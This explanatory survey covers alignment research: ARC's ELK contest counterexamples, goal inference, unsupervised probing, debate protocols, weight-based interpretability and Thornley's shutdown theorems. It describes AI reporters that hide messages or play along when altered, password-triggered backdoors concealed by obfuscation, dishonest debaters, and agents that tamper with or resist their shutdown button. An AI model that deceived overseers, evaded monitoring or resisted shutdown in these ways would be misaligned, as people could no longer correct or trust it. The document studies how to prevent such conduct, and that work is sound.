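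ARC's contest rules included a claim of the "unless" kind. ARC suspected that nobody could solve the problem with better data alone, and that training would need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. It said the most likely exception was a way to make gaming the training objective computationally difficult, probably by having the AI help to compute the objective. The entrants who rewarded answers for being both useful to another AI and consistent came close to this.

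### Sorting 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports on 30 proposals from 25 people and awards $70,000 to eight of them. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won another $15,000, but he couldn't take the money because he was on ARC's board.

Of the $274,000 that the Alignment Research Center awarded over the whole contest, $250,000 went to the 32 prizes and the rest to 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Its report on the results arranges the main families by their counterexamples and covers about 90% of the entries. These are the families that won prizes:

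| What the builder does | Winning people or teams | What the breaker describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards answers that help another AI | 16 | A reporter that hides messages in facts the camera leaves open |
| Penalises reading too much of the predictor | 6 | A case where people's beliefs take less reading to work out than the truth |
| Trains a sequence of reporters | 3 | A predictor that acquires a new way of predicting |
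| Compresses the predictor's state | 2 | A compressor that simulates people |
| Requires continuous answers | 1 | A predictor that stores sentences |
| Uses the reporter to change the predictor | 1 | A reporter that detects the change and plays along |

The sequence of reporters was meant to keep the reporter honest as predictors improve. Developers train a series of slightly better predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalise differences between one reporter and the next. For a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, a small update to an honest reporter should be simpler than a switch to simulating people. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

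The breaker supposes that a predictor can start using a second, very different way of predicting. At first it might give the new method only 1% of the weight in its forecasts, so the predictor changes smoothly. But the reporter needs a complete translation of the new method from the start. If, to use invented figures, that translation has a complexity of 5,000 and a human simulator has a complexity of 1,000, the complexity penalty favours the simulator. Training may then produce a reporter that translates the old method honestly and simulates people for the new one.

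With compression, the builder tries to discard whatever would reveal what people will believe, while keeping enough to answer questions. But one very efficient way to compress the state is to work out which worlds people would think possible and encode only those, so the encoding contains people's mistakes. The simplest version of this has to list every possible world. ARC wasn't sure that any computer could do it without a great deal of computation, so it counted the assumption that one could as a further pessimistic assumption.

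Abram Demski won a prize for the last idea in the table. Developers pick a question and an answer different from the one the reporter gave, then make the smallest change to the predictor's state that leads the reporter to give the new answer. They rerun the later parts of the prediction, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The breaker describes a reporter that checks one fixed part of the predictor. If that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If it has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a message about what to pretend and answers every question accordingly. Altering that part is the smallest change that works, so the developers' procedure selects it.

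ARC admits it made many fuzzy judgement calls and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest. The table is therefore better evidence of which ideas people often proposed than of how good they were.

### One counterexample, several proposals

The clearest case of reuse in the contest is the deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Some entrants reasoned that a human simulator must contain a model of human thinking, which developers could detect. They suggested three ways to do it:

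- Train another model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's activations.
- Measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well.
- Look for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered all three proposals with a simulator whose workings are scrambled. It gives the same answers as an ordinary simulator but is hard to adapt to any other task. ARC's extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that would let people run a program while learning almost nothing from its code. Much simpler scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals.

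Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, so the counterexample depends on how much more complex the direct translator is than the simulator. Suppose the direct translator has a complexity of 10,000, the simulator 1,000 and the scrambling 500. The scrambled simulator, at 1,500, is still far simpler than the translator. If the translator's complexity were only 1,200, the scrambled simulator would no longer be the simpler reporter.

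Favouring reporters tied to one predictor fails against a simulator that checks which predictor it has. Two other proposals tried to fix this flaw by also penalising any reporter that developers could easily transform into one that works with many predictors. ARC responded by scrambling the checking simulator, which made it as hard to transform as a new simulator would be to train.

That argument applies wherever developers judge a reporter by how easily they can turn it into something else, as long as dishonesty is simple enough to leave room for the scrambling. It does not depend on human psychology or the number of predictors.

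### Generalising too little

Demski sees the builder and breaker as partners who guard against two opposite errors, accepting a plan that will fail and rejecting one that would work. If the breaker draws too narrow a lesson from a flaw, the pair are more likely to accept a plan that will fail, because the builder fixes each flaw the breaker finds and neither asks why new ones keep appearing.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an account of work with Christiano, compares a truthful model with a mimic that predicts what people would say. Both use the same model of the world, but the truthful model also needs rules for translating its conclusions into ordinary language, so it is more complex.

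The proposal is meant to offset the extra bits that the truthful model needs. It requires the truthful answers to match the predicted human answers on the training data, which determines part of what the model would otherwise have to specify about people. In an invented example, the language rules take 1,000 bits and a description of people takes 5,000, including 1,000 for how they use language. The requirement determines those last 1,000 bits, so the truthful model needs 1,000 bits for the rules and 4,000 for the rest of the description. Its total is 5,000 bits, the same as the mimic's.

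The same method can also shorten a mimic, however. For example, the mimic's description can require its model of the world to be logically consistent and leave out the bits that consistency determines. The defender adds that requirement to the truthful model too, but if the two requirements determine some of the same bits, the bits left out may not offset all the bits the truthful model uses for language.

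Another mimic requires one part of each training example to be predictable from another part, which could determine most of the mimic's model of the world. The defender responds by checking requirements on every possible input, so that the requirements reveal nothing about the training data. The attacker then limits the requirement to documents with a particular cryptographic signature. Outsiders can't forge the signature, so the requirement again carries information about the training data. The defender can hide the data from whatever checks the requirement, but that may make the method impossible to implement.

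The new version requires agreement only on questions that people ought to understand, so the attacker describes people who understand nothing. These "humans with rocks for brains" satisfy the requirement trivially, and the write-up calls the problem "basically fatal to this approach".

Most of these attacks exploit the same weakness. The discount goes to any model that satisfies a requirement, whether or not the requirement has anything to do with honesty. The write-up points out early on how much power this gives a model, and later groups several of the attacks together as "composition problems", but its defender mostly answers them one at a time. A breaker who had stated the weakness after the second attack could have asked for a reason why only honest models would benefit, which would have been better than another patch. This is easier to see with the whole series in view, and it probably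 takes at least two attacks to tell what they have in common.

### Generalising too much

The opposite error is to reject a proposal that doesn't meet the argument's premise. Turner accuses breakers of this when he complains that they dismiss basic reinforcement learning too quickly. The feedback-modelling argument applies only to an agent that can model its own training in detail while rewards are still shaping its goals, and he and Demski disagreed about whether his diamond-seeking agent would be one. A breaker who rejects the agent before anyone has checked is assuming that the premise holds.

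The human simulator shows that labels on cases people understand can't guarantee honest answers about cases they don't. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that well-understood cases are useless, because the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes another use for them. Developers collect cases that involve no tampering and look for the normal reason why the predictor expects to see the diamond. In a new case, they test whether that reason still applies. If the diamond appears on screen for some other reason, they treat the plan as suspect.

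This method doesn't train a reporter to match people's answers, so a simulator has no labels to copy. The method may fail for other reasons, and detectors inspired by it have sometimes done poorly in experiments. But a breaker would need a new argument to rule it out, perhaps one based on a theft in which the diamond appears on screen for what looks like the normal reason.

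## Which other families have been ruled out, and how did their proponents respond?

Developers who give up on human labels can instead infer what people want from what they do, search a model for logically consistent beliefs, have two AI systems argue in front of a judge, or inspect a trained network's weights. For each approach, researchers have found a counterexample that applies well beyond a single proposal, and somebody has since tried to repair the approach.

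### Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. The function scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. The reasons for inferring goals this way are that people find it hard to write down their own, and that a goal carries over to new situations better than a copied habit does. But people don't always choose what is best for them, so inferring their goals from their choices also requires an account of their mistakes.

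*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this account a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner covers all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees the policy π and looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The family's premise is that behaviour and a general preference for simple explanations are enough to find the right pair.

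As an invented example, suppose somebody makes only two choices. In a shop that sells fruit and cake, they buy fruit. At a party that offers both, they eat cake. At least five pairs explain this:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit | Well in the shop, badly at the party |
| Cake | Badly in the shop, well at the party |
| Fruit in shops and cake at parties | Always well |
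| Cake in shops and fruit at parties | Always badly |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule: fruit in shops, cake at parties |

The first row describes somebody on a diet. An assistant would keep cake out of sight if it believed this row, and order more if it believed the second. Watching the person for longer wouldn't show which row is right, because all five always predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy.

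Their first theorem, which takes one line to prove, states that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't exclude any goal. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a helper does next, for some goal it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible helper would.

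A natural response is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build the last three rows of the table with a little extra code. For the third row, they give one point to whatever the person does and add a planner that picks the highest score.
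3. The last three rows are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

For example, suppose the policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and each extra piece of code takes 100 bits. Then every pair that fits takes at least 999,900 bits, and the pairs in the last three rows take about 1,000,100.

A realistic pair probably takes many more. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A planner would have to encode the size of this effect, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a realistic pair also contains information about whoever is judging them.

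Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture. The earlier steps assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the right pair a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann also have a second argument that doesn't need the conjecture. If you reverse both the goal and the planner, the behaviour stays the same, which is how the first two rows of the table are related. Adding two minus signs takes very few bits, so even if the realistic pair were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

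The argument covers the whole family because it assumes only that a method observes behaviour and prefers simple explanations. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the pairs in the last three rows still do well when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other bad pairs could split the complexity in whatever proportion a builder required.

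They themselves propose adding "normative assumptions", which are claims about people's goals or mistakes that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what somebody else wants.

The usual assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). β measures how reliably they choose the better option. If cake is worth 1, fruit is worth 0 and β is 3, a person picks cake about 95% of the time. Requiring β to be positive solves the problem of the minus signs, because somebody with the opposite goal would now pick fruit 95% of the time. The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because a dieter who gives in at nearly every party makes the same choices as somebody who wants cake.

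The data may not reveal this error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits the noisy model under some reward function. The model can therefore fit people's behavior well even if they don't choose the way it assumes, and the method will still return a definite reward function, which may not be theirs.

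Recent work mostly tries to improve the assumption. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as varying between individual responses, whereas earlier methods set β for a whole scenario or annotator. Earlier attempts to learn people's mistakes also assumed that a person's policy stays fixed over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption.

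Other researchers observe people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that if the environments differ enough, what a method learns will carry over to new ones, even if it hasn't fully identified the reward function. This helps with the older problem that many goals can make the same behaviour optimal in one environment. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because a person can be biased in every environment.

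They also consider inferring a person's goals from how she decides. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls his bet. She might want his money and be trusting the odds, or she might want to charm him by letting him win and be trusting his confidence. The goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell these goals apart by her decision procedure, which estimates her chances from the cards in one case and from Bob's manner in the other. But the observer would first have to work out which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob. This is again the problem of ontology identification, with a human brain in place of the predictor.

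### Finding a model's beliefs by consistency alone

Researchers can read every activation in an AI system, and some have tried to find a model's beliefs in those activations without using any labels. Beliefs should obey the laws of logic and probability. If few other things in a network obey those laws, searching for whatever does should find the model's beliefs.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A probe reads the model's activations on each version and gives the probability that the version is true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, training minimises this quantity, added up over all the questions:

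loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because a probe could otherwise make the first term zero by always outputting 0.5.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this loss doesn't favour truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let *h* be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes the first term [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The second term is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, although in this example it detects only whether the number of letters is even.

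The same construction works for any way of dividing the questions into two groups. With 20 questions there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign the answers, and every one has zero loss. Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for them. Using a slightly corrected loss, they showed that reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions doesn't change its loss.

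These theorems prove that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them, or even that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which probes training finds. In the main version of their first experiment, they asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised methods had judged the reviews well without the extra word, but adding it reduced their accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. Two simpler methods that look for the main differences between activations learned to detect the word instead of the sentiment. Many of the consistency probes did too, depending on their random starting point.

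They then replaced the word with an opinion. Each prompt said that Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of judging the review. In a subtler version, examples in the prompt showed Alice identifying topics correctly except when the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the consistency probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer.

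A probe trained on correct labels did well in all these experiments, so the activations did contain the information. The consistency probes also tended to agree with a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which activations vary most. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the consistency condition had little influence on what the probes learned.

The theorems cover only one loss function. Farquhar and colleagues speculatively suggest a way to construct counterexamples for the rest of the family. Suppose a builder adds another consistency requirement, for example that "A and B" must never be more probable than "A". The beliefs of any consistent person, even an astrologer, also meet this requirement. A language model would plausibly represent such beliefs, because it has to predict what believers write. The method could therefore find a simulated person's beliefs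 instead of the model's own knowledge, which is the human simulator problem again, even though there are no labels to imitate.

Collin Burns, who helped develop the original method, had suggested that a network might contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect far too many for this to work, because internet text reflects the views of countless political groups, cultures and famous people. They admit that their evidence for simulated beliefs is imperfect, because the probe in the film review experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

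An early repair, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove distracting features. It also states the original method's implicit premise that, once normalisation has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most noticeable remaining feature has to be knowledge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* adds a second test to logical consistency, which is that the pretrained model must be able to predict the labels easily from one another. Labels based on the number of letters in a question could be logically consistent, but they would probably score badly on this test because the model couldn't easily predict one from the others. Labeling every answer true would make the labels easy to predict, but it would break the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

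The method relies on the target concept being natural to the pretrained model. To demonstrate this, the researchers used pairs of poems and defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, since nothing would lead a model to connect quality with the sun. On the task of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people.

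*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and defines the most coherent set of answers as the one with the shortest description under that prior. Proponents have therefore moved from assuming that consistency singles out the truth to assuming that it does so in combination with what the model has already learned about which answers belong together.

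The new premise sometimes fails. Canavan and colleagues tested a less resource-intensive method that earlier work had found to be about as accurate as the one with two tests. Political leaning skewed the results of some methods, including this one. In another experiment, the prompts were about whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit. This method distinguished explicit comments from toxic ones, but all the others tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. Combining many probes by majority vote made them more robust to some distractions but not all. As of early 2026, no method of this kind was reliable on all the tests.

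### Debate with a human judge

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The full argument may be far too long for the judge to check, so one debater says that the answer follows from several subclaims, and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim the judge can assess directly.

Theorists had proved that a judge with limited computing power could settle extremely hard problems through debate if the debaters had unlimited computing power. Proponents hoped that real debaters who knew an argument was wrong could also find where it went wrong.

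Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested the idea with human debaters, mostly on physics questions. They blocked several dishonest tactics. For example, to stop debaters exploiting ambiguous wording, they let opponents question a copy of the debater who didn't know how the debate had since developed. But they couldn't block one tactic, which they called the obfuscated argument.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors, as follows:

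1. It has no factor smaller than some number *X*.
2. It has no factor larger than *X*.
3. Therefore it has no factors.

The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number has factors without revealing what they are. One of the first two steps must therefore be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing which side of *X* a factor is on. Anyone who could keep answering that question could factor the number. The honest debater therefore has to guess each time the dishonest one splits a range in two. After 20 splits there are about a million ranges, and at most two of them contain a factor.

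Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find. But they also give a recipe for less obvious cases. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, about 50% likely if the answer is wrong, and substantial enough to support the answer. The debater then defends that subclaim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had studied.

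The recipe threatens the whole family because honest arguments can look the same. They may also be long, and a single mistake may ruin them. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument contains a mistake that is too hard to find, just as an honest opponent would say of an unsound one. In both cases, almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem in iterated amplification, which also breaks hard questions into pieces.

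They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn it. They doubted that such arguments exist for many important decisions.

One reply was to stop breaking arguments down. In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which the debater writes out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can win efficiently only if the written argument is short enough to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this argument can be impossibly long even when the AI's own computation is short.

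Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to breaking arguments down but changed the opponent's job. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

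Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true subclaim, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and the prover's reward is proportional to that error. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The estimator can therefore defeat the obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

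Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³*^q^* for *q* subclaims.

That factor grows eightfold with each extra subclaim and exceeds a billion at ten subclaims, so the prover can use only a few at each step.

The estimator can use the same strategy against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It again gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but now gives the conclusion 0%. The honest prover knows this is wrong, but can show an error of only 10 percentage points on any one subclaim. The protocol compensates by raising the rewards in each round,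 but this is enough only if small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add an assumption called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong to overturn it. The ρ is then only 4, however many studies there are.

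If an argument isn't stable, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may lose too. The protocol therefore rejects some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs separately.

The first version of their main theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), when it should have considered each subclaim's probability separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are listed as authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

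The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater, Alice, states which subclaims are true. The second, Bob, calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

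For example, Alice might claim that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she claims only 50 of 99, she is wrong if even one of those papers doesn't support the conclusion, and Bob's chance of picking it may be as low as one in 50. The protocol can reject this second argument without anyone checking a paper.

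If Bob has at least a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches a false answer at least once in 64 debates on average. About 300 debates would catch it with 99% probability, whereas checking every branch would require judging 970,299 (99³) claims. Li and colleagues also improve on the guarantee of the 2025 protocol, which rewards honesty on average over many questions. Their protocol makes honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does. They prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can only put questions to the human judge.

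*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI, whose state the checker restores before every question. This method also assumes that a few errors can't change the result. The experiments are only a proof of concept, since they use majority votes that the checker could have estimated by sampling, without the AI's help.

Proponents have thus turned one of Barnes and Christiano's exceptions, the robust argument, into a precise condition with working protocols, but they haven't shown how many important questions have robust arguments. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust a delicate argument anyway if each step depends on fuzzy human judgement. That is reasonable advice for a judge, but it doesn't help when the only known argument for a true answer is delicate.

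### Judging a finished network from its weights

Developers could avoid arguments and examine the network itself. They have all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine everything the network does. This family of proposals assumes that a skilled enough analyst with a realistic amount of computing power can work out from the finished weights whether a network is safe.

The counterexample comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique behind the deliberately scrambled human simulator, can hide everything about a program, except what it does when it runs, from anyone with realistic computing power. The breaker can use it as follows:

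1. Take a network that always behaves well, and a second that behaves identically unless its input contains a secret password of 256 bits, in which case it does something catastrophic.
2. Scramble both networks.
3. An analyst who studies the scrambled weights learns no more than they could by running the networks.
4. Running them reveals a difference only if the analyst happens to enter the password, and there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

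The argument assumes only that the analyst has the finished weights and limited computing power. It therefore covers every interpretability method that starts after training ends, including probes, circuit tracing and methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as the method is required to work in the worst case. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles networks in this way, and an analyst may do well on networks that nobody has scrambled.

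ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so its plan now has developers watch the network throughout training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one ARC researcher's personal view, describes how they would record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. They might be able to collect all the structure this way even if nobody could extract it all from the finished network.

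The record would be an input to what ARC calls a mechanistic estimator, which predicts a network's average behaviour by analysing its computation. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The essay illustrates this with the problem of finding the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (roughly a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

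Suppose you check 1,000 out of 2³⁰ (about a billion) numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. Ordinary sampling assumes the rest are similar, so it divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and treats each score as uninformative about the others, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. For the same reason, it wouldn't rate a network as safe because the network passed 1,000 tests.

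ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple type. But trained networks aren't random, and what they have learned can make such an estimator wrong. The record of training is meant to correct this by giving the estimator every fact the network learns. If the network learned that a new refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer, the estimator would have that fact too, and could account for it when estimating the chance of catastrophe. Developers would then train the network to reduce the estimate.

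Much of this plan hasn't been worked out yet. According to the essay, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's earlier idea of checking whether a prediction has its normal cause, is mostly on hold because nobody has managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

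The plan also can't assess a network whose training nobody recorded, which the original family was meant to do. It assumes that developers can recognise structure as it forms. If a large network contains an unwanted subnetwork by chance before training, as Demski fears, training might only strengthen it, and a record of what training added might not show what the subnetwork does.

### What the replies have in common

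None of these replies refutes the counterexample. Each one identifies a premise that the counterexample used and changes it:

| Family | Premise the counterexample exposed | What the reply changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring goals from behaviour | Behaviour and simplicity are enough to identify a goal | Adds an assumption about how people make mistakes |
| Finding beliefs by consistency | Consistency singles out truth | Adds the pretrained model's sense of which answers belong together |
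| Debate | A debater who knows an argument is wrong can find the flaw | Gives up arguments that a few errors could overturn |
| Judging finished weights | The weights reveal enough to an analyst with limited computing power | Adds a record of training |

The new premises differ in how easy they are to check. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob can calculate whether an argument is too sensitive before the debate continues. Developers can test whether truth is the most natural pattern for a model to learn, but only on questions whose answers they already know. Behaviour alone can't confirm an assumption about human error, because people with different goals and different errors can behave identically. ARC's premise isn't yet precise enough to test.

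## What do impossibility theorems about alignment rule out?

Someone who proves a theorem has to state its premises first, whereas a breaker who describes a failure usually works out afterwards which premise it depended on. Readers of the theorem therefore know exactly which proposals it covers, and a builder can't escape it by changing a detail that the premises don't mention. But premises chosen to make a proof possible may not match anything developers would build. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every method that infers goals from behaviour alone, but not a method that adds an assumption about human error.

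Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* sorts impossibility theorems by how they work: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs and intractability. A trade-off theorem shows that several desirable properties can't all hold at once. An indistinguishability theorem describes two systems that look the same to whoever checks them but differ in a way that matters. An intractability theorem shows that finding an answer takes too long.

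### Why an agent might care about its off switch

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest why this is hard.

In the first, an agent can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The choice changes only the probability of pressing. The theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

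- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A.

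Such an agent will try either to prevent the button from being pressed or to get somebody to press it, depending on which future it prefers. Tampering makes that future more likely, and the agent has no reason to avoid it.

The agent can be trusted to leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. The second theorem suggests that this will be rare. It also assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent, the slightest improvement to either option would make the agent prefer that one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five of them in a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers more facts. The agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one, so in at least 30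 it has a preference about when it shuts down.

The third theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes tamper with its shutdown button, even though tampering usually takes time and energy. A useful fact-finding agent should prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it shuts down after finding its 50 facts or runs for another day and finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts today to avoid shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown, and agents generally need patience to be useful.

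Thornley concludes from the theorems that developers can be sure an agent won't tamper with the button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the premises. They can therefore ask which premise a proposal violates, whether they could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help prevent tampering.

| Premise to break | Proposal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences don't depend on what else is on offer | Adjust the agent's goal so that it is always indifferent to the button | Earlier researchers found several ways in which such agents still fail |
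| The agent doesn't mind tampering | Train it to dislike tampering | It may learn to avoid only the tricks it met in training |
| The agent is patient | Reward quick results | It becomes less useful |
| Preferences are complete | Train it to have no preference about when it shuts down | The agent may take reckless risks |

Developers could also violate a premise by building an agent that can't think one step ahead, but such an agent would be of little use. Thornley's brief 2024 review found no premise that clearly passed both tests.

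### Giving up complete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues for the last row of the table. People often have incomplete preferences. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If you were exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint, you would prefer mint with chips to pistachio.

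POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. Thornley wants agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but choose at random between lives of different lengths. To train such agents, developers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and keep them from seeing or remembering their earlier choices.

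An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces a straight choice between a short life and a long one, because whatever it does leaves some chance of each. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
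|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the two actions separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown. It ignores how likely each shutdown time is, much as you might ignore your chance of dying if you were certain that you couldn't change it.

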